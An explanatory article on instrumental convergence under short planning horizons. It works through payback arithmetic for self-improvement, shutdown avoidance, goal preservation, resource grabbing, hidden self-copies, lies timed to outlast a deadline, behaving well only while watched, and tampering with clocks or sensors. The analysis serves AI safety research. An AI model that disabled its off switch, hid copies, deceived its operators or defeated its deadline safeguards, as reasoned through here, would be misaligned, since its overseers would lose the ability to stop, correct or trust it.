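# Instrumental convergence under short planning horizons: which convergent goals become less likely

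## Convergent goals and what a planning horizon is

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to share some intermediate ones. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. A convergent instrumental goal is an intermediate goal, such as survival or money, that helps with a wide range of final goals. The idea matters in the study of artificial intelligence (AI) because it lets researchers make a prediction about a machine even when nobody knows its final goal. The machine will probably do better at that goal if it stays switched on and has more resources.

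Most of the reasoning behind that prediction depends on how far into the future the machine cares about outcomes. A machine has reason to stay on now because it can act later, and to gather resources now because it can use them later. An agent that cared only about the next hour would gain nothing from surviving the night or starting an improvement that takes a week. Whether the convergent goals fade in such an agent, and which fade first, depends on what each goal is meant to achieve and on what "short" means.

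### The list of goals and the reasons for it

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot has a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot wins no games while unplugged, so it has reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has reason to acquire computing power, a better search algorithm, and money for chess books and tutors. And it has reason to resist anyone who wants to add checkers to its goals, since it would then play less chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states the argument for self-protection as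 a single conditional about a chess player and an off switch.

The arguments for convergent goals depend on time. Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that better algorithms are attractive because they bring "better performance forever". The 2013 article adds that an efficiency gain uses resources once but brings benefits over the system's whole lifetime, and that resources acquired early can be used for longer. These arguments treat the goals as investments, whose value depends on how long the system counts the returns. Even the one-sentence argument changes with a deadline. If the robot's goal is to play the best chess it can until six o'clock, being shut down at five would take away an hour of chess, but being shut down at seven would not affect its goal.

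In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual form. He argues that some intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and more resources.

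Bostrom's case for self-preservation supposes that the agent has "some final goal that extends some way into the future". Such an agent has a reason to survive because it can often help bring the goal about if it is still around later. Bostrom does not argue that most final goals reach into the future, though some of his examples do by definition, such as calculating the digits of pi indefinitely or maximising the paperclips in all the space an agent could ever reach. Because the argument is conditional, an agent whose concerns end today is not a counterexample to it. "Some way" could also be very short, so an agent whose goal reaches one hour ahead still has a reason to last the hour.

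Goal-content integrity depends on the same condition. An agent is more likely to act on its present goals in the future if it still has them then, but this matters only if the agent takes that future into account. Bostrom considers this goal more fundamental than survival in a sense, at least for software. A program that can copy itself or switch bodies may lose little when one copy stops, as long as something with the same goals continues.

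Bostrom attaches no explicit condition about the future to cognitive enhancement or technology, but he says that either may not be worth the effort. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, so an agent may prefer to do without it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. New technology likewise has to be useful enough to justify obtaining it and learning to use it. In a footnote, Bostrom lists "a very high discount rate that strongly discourages investment" among the reasons why even a superintelligence without rivals might leave some technology undeveloped. He puts a very high value on cognitive enhancement in one special case, where the agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

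Bostrom makes his strongest claims about resource acquisition, but two of his examples could mislead anyone thinking about short horizons. In the first, an agent that cares only about one small region of space still has reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, since it could use the surplus to defend the region or to calculate how best to use it. This argument does not carry over to an agent that cares only about a short period of time, because resources it gathers after that period can't help it during the period. In the second, an agent that wants just 32 paperclips may go on acquiring resources without limit to check and recheck that it has made them, so long as the checking sacrifices nothing it values. This goal has no deadline, so the example tells us little about an agent with a short horizon.

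*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) shortens the list of convergent goals to self-improvement, preservation of self and goals, and resource acquisition. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) suggests that many, if not all, of the listed goals are forms of power-seeking. Turner and colleagues had earlier defined a numerical measure of power, called POWER. Among the critics of the thesis whom Tarsney discusses, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals converge but does not count power among them, while Thorstad doubts that the formal results on power support much worry about catastrophe. Tarsney himself finds at least an element of truth in the claim about power but thinks it may have little predictive value.

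His formal version shows why a claim about "most goals" may not cover short-sighted agents. He asks what an agent would do with a randomly chosen utility function, with no outcome favoured in advance. An agent that cares about nothing after today ranks any two futures as exactly equal if they differ only from tomorrow on. If the outcomes include tomorrow's events, a randomly chosen function would almost never have so many exact ties, so a result that holds for nearly all functions could fail for this agent's.

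### Forms of a short horizon

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead outcomes still affect its choice of action. The usual formal definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. The agent receives some reward at each time step and chooses the course of action with the greatest weighted sum of future rewards, where the horizon is the rule that sets the weights.

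With a fixed window of T steps, the agent counts rewards up to step T in full and ignores later ones, so it has fewer steps left to consider as it approaches T. With a rolling window of N steps, the agent always counts the next N steps. Discounting has no cutoff. The agent multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, for each step of delay, so a reward k steps away has weight γ^k. For γ below 1, the weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as an effective length of 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. This length is only a rough guide, since at γ = 0.9 about 35 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step.

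At γ = 0 the agent values only the immediate reward, so it is perfectly myopic. The Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, describes a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question, and suggests that such an agent might lack instrumental incentives. How short-sighted the agent is in practice depends on the length of a step. If one step is one answer that takes an hour to compute, computing power is useful during that hour.

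A small example shows how the forms weigh the same future. An agent can start working immediately and earn a reward of 1 at every step, or it can spend three steps building better tools, with no reward, and then earn 2 at every step. The two plans have earned the same after six steps, and the builder is ahead from the seventh on. The payback time of an investment is how long it takes to recover the reward given up to make it, which is six steps here. The last column gives the reward an agent working from the start would lose if it were shut down right after its first step.

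| Horizon | Work at once | Build first | Choice at the start | Loss from shutdown after step one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 10 steps | 10 | 14 | build | 9 |
| Window of 5 steps | 5 | 4 | work | 4 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 194.1 | build | 99 |
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 14.6 | build | 9 |
| γ = 0.8 | 5 | 5.1 | build | 4 |
| γ = 0 | 1 | 0 | work | 0 |

Whether a window is fixed or rolling makes no difference at the first step, but it does later. If an agent with a fixed window of 10 has not built its tools by the time five steps remain, building them is no longer worthwhile, and at the last step it loses nothing by being shut down afterwards. An agent with a rolling window of 10 always has nine further steps to lose if it is shut down. An agent with a rolling window of 5 never builds the tools, however long it runs, so over 100 steps it earns 100 instead of the 194 it would have earned by building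 them.

A discounting agent may build tools even when its effective length, 1/(1−γ), is shorter than the payback time. At γ = 0.8 the effective length is five steps, but the agent still builds because the discounted rewards from later steps are just enough to make building worthwhile. The switch comes where 2γ³ = 1, at γ of about 0.79. A discounting agent therefore shouldn't be treated as if it had a window of length 1/(1−γ). An agent with a five-step window doesn't build tools, but it would still lose four fifths of its reward through an early shutdown, so a horizon too short for investment can still be long enough for self-preservation.

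Bostrom makes the related point that discounting the future does not by itself make an agent stop sending out space probes as the resources they bring in lie further in the future. Suppose a probe sent at step t uses c resources and returns r after d more steps. Its value at the start is γ^t(γ^d·r − c). The factor γ^t shrinks both terms equally and never changes the sign, so if a probe is worth sending today, the same kind of probe is worth sending a million years from now. A long delay d between launch and return can stop the agent. A fixed window also stops the expansion, because no probe is worth sending unless its return arrives before step T.

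Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent that judges a whole history only by its final state. Such an agent gathers resources along the way when it can later recover whatever it uses to get them, which they call a "cheap lunch". Their example is solar panels, which take energy to produce and later give it back. If the run ended before then, the agent would not recover all the energy it had used.

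A shutdown date gives an agent a short horizon, in the sense used here, only if the agent also values nothing after that date. In the undated essay *Stopping Superintelligence*, Tyler considers machines that are to stop at a set time. If such a machine has preferences about the world after it stops, it has a motive to arrange that world in advance, for instance through subcontractors. If it values nothing after, say, 2100, it has no such motive, but it also has no concern about the waste it leaves behind.

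### Four things called a horizon

How far ahead an agent's goals reach is different from how far ahead it can predict. Bostrom illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares in the normal way about his whole future, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man may be excellent at prediction and planning. In the same way, an agent could forecast next year in detail and be indifferent to it. Another agent might have goals a century away but foresee only the coming week. It would still have some reason to survive and to save, since survival and savings are useful in circumstances it cannot yet describe.

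An agent's planning horizon can also differ from the length of its training episodes. An episode is one bounded run, in training or in use, over which reward is added up. If engineers train an agent in ten-minute episodes, nothing that happens in the eleventh minute affects its score. An agent that cares only about those ten minutes and one with longer-term aims might score equally well, so engineers could not tell them apart by their scores alone. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of agent training tends to produce.

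METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for models, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, often 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. This time horizon measures ability, not how far into the future a model's goals extend. A model might finish a week of human work in an afternoon and give no weight to anything after that day, or it might fail at every task longer than a minute and still prefer, in each small choice, whatever serves an aim decades away.

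Ability does affect the planning horizon indirectly, because deadlines are measured in hours, while the time an investment takes to become worthwhile is measured in steps. Suppose the agent in the table takes one hour per step and cares only about the next five hours. It does not build. If it were twice as fast, it could take ten steps in those five hours, and it would build. How much an agent can do in a day therefore matters as much as the deadline in a proposal such as an agent that cares only about a single day.

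## The argument that a short deadline weakens convergent goals

Shavit (2021), in *Are limited-horizon agents a good heuristic for the off-switch problem?*, imagined a far more powerful successor to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games. For one day, this agent would maximise the expected amount of money in a particular bank account. After that, it would maximise the probability of its own shutdown. Satellites or deep-space probes would agree on the time, which would make the clock hard to tamper with.

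Shavit posted the idea on an online forum on 5 December 2021 and asked whether anyone had discussed such fixed-window rewards before. He started from the familiar story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Its goal has no limit in time, in area, or in how certain it must be of success, and a one-day deadline would limit the time. He expected that the agent could still do a lot of damage, since its goal would still differ from what people want, but that the damage would probably stay limited and not end the world. He also claimed that capability gain and avoiding shutdown are "much less likely to be convergent instrumental goals" for an agent that plans over a short fixed horizon. He still considered hidden copies and short-term deception possible.

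He offered all this as a rule of thumb that governments, companies and armed forces could spread or enforce, and did not claim it was certain to be safe. He also acknowledged that an agent with no goals beyond the day is no help in stopping another group from building a dangerous system later.

One commenter objected that this agent doesn't have a limited horizon, because its objective merely changes at a set time. Shavit answered that the agent gets no reward for money added after the day ends, so its best plan is to make as much as it can and then switch off. It also gets no reward for staying off, so it has no reason to stop people from turning it on again. His argument further assumes that making more money matters more to the agent than raising the probability of its shutdown from, say, 0.9999 to 0.99999. If that holds, the agent behaves during the day much like one with a fixed 24-hour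 window.

### When an improvement pays for itself

Shavit argued in words, but a general form of the earlier choice between working at once and building tools first can illustrate his claim about capability gain. Suppose an agent that starts work at once produces one unit of output per hour, or T units over a window of T hours. If it spends the first k hours improving itself instead, it then works at m units per hour for the remaining T − k hours. The improvement pays if

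m(T − k) > T, or equivalently T > km/(m − 1).

The right-hand side is the break-even time. If the agent needs ten hours to double its speed (k = 10 and m = 2), the break-even time is 20 hours. In a 24-hour window, the agent does better by improving itself first, since it produces 28 units instead of 24. In a 12-hour window, improving itself first would leave it with only 4 units instead of 12, so it should start work at once.

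Making an improvement larger shortens the payback time only up to a point. If the same ten hours made the agent ten times faster, the payback time would fall from 20 hours to about 11. It always exceeds k, however large m is, because the agent needs time to use the improvement after making it. An agent with a 12-hour window therefore has no reason to begin an improvement that takes 12 hours or more. A deadline weakens the case for small improvements most, since a ten-hour effort that makes the agent 10 per cent faster takes 110 hours to pay back.

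An agent also needs a longer window when the result is uncertain. If the ten-hour effort has only an even chance of doubling the agent's speed, and otherwise achieves nothing, the average speed afterwards is 1.5 times the original, and the effort is worthwhile only if the window is longer than 30 hours. A one-day agent that would accept a guaranteed doubling should turn down this gamble.

A goal is convergent only if many different agents have reason to pursue it. Suppose a trading program can double its speed in five hours, a theorem-proving program can do the same in ten, and a factory-scheduling program can raise its output by half in 40. Their payback times are 10, 20 and 120 hours. With a window of 1,000 hours, all three have reason to improve themselves. With 24 hours, only the trading and theorem-proving programs do, and with 12 hours, only the trading program does. In one sense, then,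 capability gain becomes "less likely" as the window shrinks, because it is worth the time for a smaller share of agents.

The incentive for self-improvement fades more gradually as the deadline shortens if the agent can stop improving itself partway. Suppose each hour of improvement adds 0.1 to the agent's speed, so that x hours give a total output of (1 + 0.1x)(T − x). For windows longer than ten hours, the best choice of x is (T − 10)/2. The agent would then spend 495 hours of a 1,000-hour window on improving itself, seven hours of a 24-hour window, and one hour of a 12-hour window. The 12-hour agent would therefore still take a small part of the ten-hour upgrade, even though it would refuse the whole upgrade.

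For a discounting agent, the threshold in the tool-building example was 2γ³ = 1. More generally, if an improvement takes k hours and makes the agent m times faster, working at once is worth 1/(1 − γ) and improving first is worth mγ^k/(1 − γ), so improving first is better if mγ^k > 1. For k = 10 and m = 2, this requires an hourly discount factor above about 0.933. At γ = 0.9, an agent would give up 24 hours of work for an improvement that made it 13 times faster, while an agent with a fixed 24-hour window would not do so for any improvement. Shavit's claim is therefore stronger for the fixed window he proposed than for short-sightedness in general.

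### When avoiding shutdown is worth the effort

Shutdown is similar, except that the agent is protecting output it already expects. Suppose people will shut the agent down at hour s of a T-hour window with probability p. The agent expects to lose p(T − s) hours of output, so it has reason to spend up to that much time preventing the shutdown. If there is a 10 per cent chance of shutdown at hour 12, preventing it is worth up to 1.2 hours in a 24-hour window and 98.8 hours in a 1,000-hour window.

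The limit falls to zero if the shutdown comes at the deadline. But with a very long window, even a remote danger justifies a lot of effort. If an agent has a window of a million hours (about 114 years), a one-in-ten-thousand chance of early shutdown reduces its expected output by roughly 100 hours' worth.

These figures measure how much time the agent would give up, and they can overstate the effect of a short window. As a share of total output, the expected loss only doubles, from 5 per cent in the 24-hour case to about 10 per cent in the 1,000-hour case. The share matters when preventing shutdown involves a risk instead of a delay. Suppose the agent can disable its off switch instantly, but people may notice and shut it down on the spot. The attempt is worthwhile if the probability of getting caught is below p(T − s)/T, which is 5 per cent for the 24-hour agent and just under 10 per cent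 for the 1,000-hour agent. A short window therefore strongly discourages slow, laborious ways of avoiding shutdown, but has much less effect on quick, risky ones.

An example in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, shows that even a short errand can give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. A sufficiently intelligent machine with the goal of fetching coffee will understand that it fails if someone switches it off before it has finished, so disabling the off switch becomes a subgoal. Russell summarizes this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and he applies the same reasoning to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

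Coffee also differs from money because a partly finished errand produces no coffee, while money already in the account stays there after a shutdown. The formula p(T − s) leaves this out. If an errand takes ten minutes and there is a 10 per cent chance of shutdown at minute nine, the robot risks losing all ten minutes of work. The expected loss is therefore one minute, not the 0.1 minutes that the formula gives. For such a task, the incentive to avoid shutdown does not weaken until the task is finished. It then disappears if the robot wants only to have delivered the coffee.

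Spare time can further reduce how much preventing shutdown interferes with the task. If the robot has 15 minutes for a ten-minute errand, it can spend up to five minutes on the off switch and still deliver the coffee on time. A small task with a generous deadline may therefore leave more time for avoiding shutdown than a large task with a tight one.

*You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow* (2022), a post by the researcher davidad, does a similar calculation for a laundry-folding robot with a ten-minute horizon. If the robot can secure itself in two minutes, doing so may be worthwhile once it puts the chance of premature shutdown above 20 per cent. This is the formula above with T = 10 and s = 0, since two minutes is 20 per cent of ten. Davidad still considers this much better than an infinite horizon, where an agent could multiply even a tiny chance of shutdown by everything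 it might ever do with the resources of the universe.

### The goals one by one

An agent with a deadline has reason to protect its survival only until then. How much a short deadline weakens this goal depends on how much time and effort the protection takes. An agent with a day to work might not build a backup power supply, but it might turn off a setting that lets its operators stop it, if that takes only a few seconds.

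Almost the same arithmetic applies to keeping one's goals unchanged. If people will change the agent's goal at hour s with probability p, and the changed agent would still do a fraction q of the original work, the expected loss is p(1 − q)(T − s). For example, Omohundro's chess robot might play half as much chess after learning to value checkers as well. With the figures used for shutdown, a 10 per cent chance of the change at hour 12 of 24, its expected loss is 0.6 hours of chess, half the loss from shutdown. It loses nothing if its owners make the change after the window closes, so an agent with a one-day goal would have no reason of this kind to resist retraining the next morning.

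In the discussion under his post, Shavit suggested that an agent that wants to keep its reward function intact might also want to keep the timer inside that function. Goal preservation would then be useful to the people who set the deadline. Suppose someone offered to move the agent's deadline from hour 24 to hour 1,000. The agent would then spend its first day on investments and have less money in the account at hour 24. That outcome is worse under its current goal, so the agent has reason to refuse.

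A short deadline affects which resources an agent has reason to acquire more than whether it has reason to acquire any. An agent with a day to work has no use for a factory that takes a year to build, but it can use computing power rented by the hour. It also has less reason to look after what it owns. A trader who wants the highest possible balance at midnight would sell equipment that earns money slowly, and would borrow as much as possible if the debts fell due the next day. In Shavit's example, money is the agent's final goal as well as a means, so the deadline does not reduce its interest in money. It favours the quickest ways of getting it, including theft.

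Of the convergent goals, capability gain depends most directly on whether the work saves more time than it takes before the deadline. A short deadline rules out long projects, such as training a better version of the agent over several weeks, but many smaller improvements are still worthwhile. A program that takes half an hour to write and makes the agent three times faster at its task saves time overall after 45 minutes, so even an agent with a two-hour window should write it. A short deadline therefore makes capability gain less likely only for improvements that are slow compared with the window.

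New technology usually takes longest to yield a net benefit when the agent has to invent it, because research is slow and often fails. An agent that cares about only one day has no reason to do six months of research, however large the eventual gain in output. Bostrom similarly remarks that a very high discount rate can leave technologies undeveloped. But adopting existing technology, such as by installing a program or using an online service, can yield a net benefit within minutes.

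The payback times in this table are rough guesses for a software agent.

| Goal | Typical payback time | Effect of a short window | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Minutes if prevention is easy, days if it requires backups or defences | The agent will spend at most p(T − s) hours on it, and nothing if shutdown falls at the deadline | Cheap precautions and protection of an unfinished task |
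| Unchanged goals | Similar to survival | Changes after the deadline no longer matter | Resistance to changes during the task, including a change of deadline |
| Resources | Minutes for renting or taking, months or years for building | The agent prefers quick gains and neglects upkeep | Borrowing, theft, and using up what it has |
| Capability gain | Under an hour for a simple tool, weeks for retraining | An improvement loses its value once its payback time exceeds the time left | Quick improvements |
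| New technology | Minutes or hours for adopting, months or years for inventing | Invention usually stops being worthwhile | Use of existing technology |

A short horizon also affects what an agent does with power it already has. An agent with long-term goals can expect almost any kind of power to be useful again, so it has reason to keep it for a very long time. It can also accept temporary disadvantages to gain power later, for example by behaving well until people give it more freedom. A myopic agent has much less time, and it is more likely to give up a form of power once it has finished using it. If it seized a thousand servers to complete a calculation by midnight, it would have no use for them afterward.

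An agent that gives up power in this sense only stops defending it. If it cares about nothing after midnight, it has no reason to spend time before then returning the servers in good order. It might leave its programs running or the owners' data deleted. People could probably recover control more easily than from an agent that wanted to keep it, but they would still have to repair the damage.

### How the safe length depends on capability

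Replying to Shavit, one commenter argued that shortening an agent's horizon does not make it steadily safer. If the agent has the right goals, the commenter thought, a long horizon is best, and shortening it at first makes things worse because the agent willingly destroys resources for short-term prosperity. Past some point, which depends on the agent's capability, the agent becomes relatively easy to control and too short-sighted to be very destructive. An extremely capable agent might do a lot of damage within hours, and the commenter considered even a horizon of seconds risky.

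The payback formula shows part of the reason. Suppose a more capable agent can double its speed in one hour instead of ten. With k = 1 and m = 2, the payback time falls from 20 hours to two. In a 12-hour window, the less capable agent does best by starting work at once, but the more capable one can produce 22 units instead of 12 by improving itself first. To remove that incentive, its developers would have to shorten the window to two hours or less.

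The difference grows if the agent can repeat the improvement. If every further doubling also takes one hour, another doubling is worthwhile whenever the agent has more than two hours left. In a 12-hour window, it would therefore double its speed ten times and work for the last two hours, producing 2,048 units, about 170 times as much as by starting work at once. Constant doubling times are a generous assumption, because improvements usually become harder to find. If each doubling took twice as long as the one before, the agent would stop after three, which take seven hours, and produce 40 units in the remaining five. It would still spend more than half of the window on capability gain.

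A more capable agent can also avoid shutdown in less time. In the earlier example, preventing a shutdown was worth at most 1.2 hours to an agent with a 24-hour window. An agent that needs three hours to disable the off switch should therefore leave it alone, but one that needs only 20 minutes should disable it, even if the goal, the deadline and the chance of shutdown are the same.

An agent may also be dangerous without preparing first. If it can already break into banks, the one-day goal gives it reason to start immediately, and even a one-hour deadline may leave time for a great deal of theft. The two inequalities describe only how much the agent gains by preparing or protecting itself, so they don't limit the harm it can do with the abilities it starts with.

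A shorter window still rules out more investments for an agent of given ability, so the commenter's point doesn't reverse Shavit's argument. It does undermine the idea that one day, or any other fixed length of time, is short enough for every agent. Davidad's example also depends on ability. He argues that a single laundry robot with a ten-minute horizon has no incentive to begin taking over the world, assuming a takeover needs at least a day. His argument would need to be reconsidered for a machine that could do in ten minutes what he expected to take a day. Some researchers have responded by looking at much more extreme forms of myopia, although it is hard to get useful work out of such short-sighted systems.

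## Copies, deception and other objections to the argument

A one-day agent can still use any strategy that works within the day, including the hidden copies and short-term deception that Shavit conceded. It might also try to postpone its deadline. Its owner will probably want to run it again the next day.

### Hidden copies

For a program, the quickest way to get more done is often to run more copies. Suppose an agent with a 24-hour window spends the first hour renting servers and installing itself on them, and ten copies then work in parallel for the remaining 23 hours. Together they put in 230 worker-hours, compared with 24 for a single agent. By the payback inequality, the set-up is worthwhile in any window longer than about 67 minutes.

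A deadline can therefore favour parallel growth over slow growth. Suppose the agent must choose between the hour of copying and 100 hours of research that would make it 20 times faster. In a 1,000-hour window, research yields 18,000 units of output and copying yields 9,990. In a 24-hour window, the agent could not finish the research, so only copying helps.

These figures assume that the work divides perfectly. If a fifth of it must be done in sequence, ten workers are only about 3.6 times as fast as one, and the day's output falls from 230 units to about 82. If half must be, the output is about 42 units, and if none of the work divides, the agent has wasted an hour. Making money probably falls in between, since ten traders can watch ten markets but may compete for the same bargains.

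The agent may also have to keep the copies secret. Suppose that anyone who discovers them will shut everything down and take the money back. If the work is perfectly divisible, copying is worthwhile as long as the chance of discovery is below about 90 per cent. If half the work is sequential, the limit is about 43 per cent.

Copies also protect against shutdown. In the earlier example of a possible shutdown at hour 12, a spare copy that takes five minutes to start could save nearly all of the 1.2 hours of output the agent expects to lose. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) extends the usual list of instrumental goals to include the survival and resources of other agents with sufficiently similar objectives, such as copies and slightly modified versions.

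Whether a copy helps an agent depends partly on whether the two share a goal. Shavit's agent wants money in one particular account, so a copy with the same goal would also try to put money in that account. If an agent cares only about the reward for its own current actions, however, each copy would care about its own reward. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this point about AI systems that seek reward or something close to it. Separate instances of such systems generally share no goal, which makes them easier to defend against, though the article still describes them as a serious risk.

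Shavit replied to the copying objection that the copies would have no reason to pursue reward after the deadline, so he hoped someone could find a patch. Whether he is right depends partly on how the designers write the deadline. If it is a calendar time, as in his proposal, every exact copy stops pursuing money at the same moment. If it is "24 hours after starting", a copy that starts at hour 20 keeps pursuing money until hour 44, and it can make another copy before then.

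The original agent has some reason to prefer copies that share its deadline, just as it has reason to refuse a later deadline for itself. But it doesn't care what its copies do after hour 24. Suppose it can choose between two programs that earn equally well until hour 24, when one stops and the other keeps trading. It values them equally, and if adding the stop takes even a minute of work, it will leave the stop out. A one-day agent therefore has no reason to make sure its copies stop, so its designers have to build that in.

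This is a case of a more general problem with sub-agents, which are agents that another agent builds to help with its goal. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent with three safety interlocks: a stop button, a limit on how many steps it may run, and a limit on its power. The agent plans as if the interlocks did not exist, so it has no direct reason to disable them. Planning this way also makes it unlikely to build interlocks into a sub-agent, since they would not improve its score. The power limit may stop the main agent before it finishes building a sub-agent that would make the pair too powerful. If the pair passes the limit only after the sub-agent has started, the main agent stops but the sub-agent keeps running. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping sub-agents in an emergency "still unsolved".

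Shavit's agent is an easier case than Holtman's in one respect. Holtman's agent plans beyond its time limit, so it would gain from a sub-agent that kept working. A one-day agent would gain nothing from such a sub-agent, so it has no reason to resist a rule that its copies must stop, as long as following the rule doesn't reduce what it can achieve before the deadline.

Shutdowns during the planning window are harder for the argument to handle. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* considers an agent that pursues one goal until someone presses a shutdown button, and warns that it might create child agents that pursue the same goal and resist shutdown. A one-day agent that expects interference at noon has the same reason to build child agents that resist shutdown at noon. These may still resist shutdown the next day unless it gives them a deadline too.

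The designers could write a penalty for copies into the goal, for example by deducting money for every copy still running at hour 24. The deduction would affect the agent's choices because it falls within the window. But the designers can only deduct money for copies that someone finds, so the agent would have a reason to hide them better. The designers would also have to decide what counts as a copy. A short trading script the agent wrote at noon is not strictly a copy, but it could run for years.

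### Lies that need to last a day

Shavit saw no clear reason for his agent to deceive people beyond its window, but an agent may still gain by deceiving them within it. Suppose an agent with a one-day deadline would earn $100 by trading honestly and could earn another $50 by sending a customer a false invoice. The customer will check the invoice at hour 30 and have the account frozen. The deadline will have passed by then, so the agent gains $50 by lying and loses nothing it cares about.

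The agent has less reason to lie if the customer might check before the deadline. If the customer does so with probability c and the agent then loses everything, lying has an expected payoff of 150(1 − c), compared with 100 for honesty. The agent does better by lying only if c is below one third.

An agent with a 1,000-hour window would earn about $4,170 by trading honestly at the same rate. If the invoice led to a frozen account at hour 30, it would give up nearly all of that for $50. A long horizon thus gives even a badly motivated agent some reason to protect its reputation. A short horizon can remove that reason, which makes some lies more attractive.

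A short deadline does rule out plans that require years of pretending to behave well. Suppose that pretending reduces an agent's output by a tenth for five years, after which people trust it with enough resources to produce ten times its normal output. Over 20 years, it would produce as much as it would in about 154 years without pretending. Over a single day, it would lose 2.4 hours of output and gain nothing.

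But people may trust an agent much sooner than that. If its operators watch it closely for the first hour and then leave it alone, a one-day agent has reason to behave well for that hour. The operators would do better to watch for the whole day or to hide when they are watching. An inspection the next morning can help them repair damage and decide whether to run the agent again, but it won't deter the agent.

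A commenter on a forum post titled *The Shutdown Problem* makes a related argument about agents that take their shutdown time as given and choose the best plan for the time they have. The commenter argues that tricking people or hiding things from them will often be a good plan for some shutdown time, and that the agent may then avoid shutdown as a side effect.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as giving up reward now for more reward later, which suggests that a perfectly myopic agent should not deceive. But an agent that sends false invoices deceives without giving up any reward. The essay also notes that a myopic agent could have a goal that calls for deception at every step. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic does not guarantee that it is safe. The essay considers such goals unlikely to matter in practice because they seem more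 complicated than most reasonable training objectives.

### Tampering with the clock

Carlsmith, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, remarks that an AI system may be able to manipulate the measure of time its deadline depends on, for instance by finding ways to stop and start its internal clock. If an agent's window is 1,000 of its own processing steps, it could set up helpers, pause itself for a month and resume with nearly all of its steps left.

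Whether it has any reason to do so depends on exactly what it wants. Suppose an agent with a 24-hour window can spend four hours trying to stop its clock for 100 hours, with an even chance of success. If it wants as much money as possible in the account by midnight, the attempt would waste four hours, because stopping the clock does not delay midnight. If it wants the highest balance before its clock reads midnight, the attempt raises its expected working time from 24 hours to 70. The first goal gives the agent reason to keep the clock accurate, as Shavit hoped. But designers may find it difficult to choose which of the two goals an agent ends up with. Carlsmith points out that much of machine learning searches for systems that score well and gives designers little direct control over the systems' objectives. The two agents would score equally well as long as their clocks stayed accurate.

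Shavit acknowledged that the agent might want to postpone its deadline and proposed a clock that would be very hard to alter. Ten years before the agent starts, its designers launch a space probe that carries a secret cryptographic key. The probe broadcasts the time and signs each message with the key, and the agent accepts only messages with a valid signature. To forge a later deadline, the agent would have to break the cryptography or reach the probe.

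He also suggested that the reward for shutting down should fall over time, slowly at first so that the agent doesn't rush to switch itself off, and then much faster, perhaps after the first month. He thought the important case was an agent only slightly more capable than people. Such an agent might catch the probe if it first became vastly more capable, but the research needed for that would take a long time, might fail, and would use up its shutdown reward.

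This reply works only if the agent can gain only a limited amount from defeating the clock. Suppose shutting down is worth 100 points today and 40 points after a 40-day research project, and the project has a 1 per cent chance of success. The agent should start the project only if success is worth more than 6,000 extra points. An extra day of trading might not be worth that much, but unlimited time to trade would be.

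Holtman faces the same difficulty with an agent that uses a sensor to count the paperclips it has made. If tampering could make the sensor report a number such as 10^10000, even a 1 per cent chance of success would make tampering very attractive. He would count no more than, say, 5,000 paperclips per step, which limits the possible gain. He would also surround the sensor and the agent's computer with alarms and subtract a penalty whenever they detect an intrusion. If the penalty is 200 times the greatest possible gain, even a plan with a 99 per cent chance of going undetected has an expected penalty of twice that gain. For a clock, the cap would have to apply to the total reward, because an agent that stops the clock gets more steps.

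Signatures also protect only part of the clock. They show that a message came from the probe, but the agent might block later messages so that the last one still reads hour 23. The designers could treat a missing message as the end of the day. The program that checks the signatures is harder to protect because it runs on the agent's own computer, and an agent that can rewrite it does not need to break the cryptography.

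Once the day is over, Shavit's agent tries to maximise the probability of its own shutdown, which gives it another incentive to manipulate people if it can't switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that this worry about agents that want to shut down is not so serious, because an agent with access to its own off-button will press it. Shavit likewise proposed giving his agent a switch and making it very difficult for people to stop the agent from using it.

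### A new agent every day

The owner of a one-day agent usually has a longer horizon than the agent. A commenter under Shavit's post argued that someone who wants their bank balance to keep growing will deploy a new copy every day. Each copy could earn more if the previous one had prepared a profitable trade for it, so a sequence of one-day agents might come to seek power much as a long-term agent would. The owner could deploy a different agent each day, but would then lose the profit from that preparation and might fall behind competitors.

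Shavit replied that the agents can't make such a deal. The first agent values only money that arrives by the end of the first day, so the second agent can't repay it for any help. He thought repetition wouldn't change this, because each agent would still be indifferent to everything after its own day.

The commenter then compared agent A, which maximises its expected return over one day, with agent A′, which maximises its expected return over ten days on the assumption that the owner will start a new copy of A′ every day. The commenter claimed that A′ would earn more per day than A on average over a long enough period, such as 100 days.

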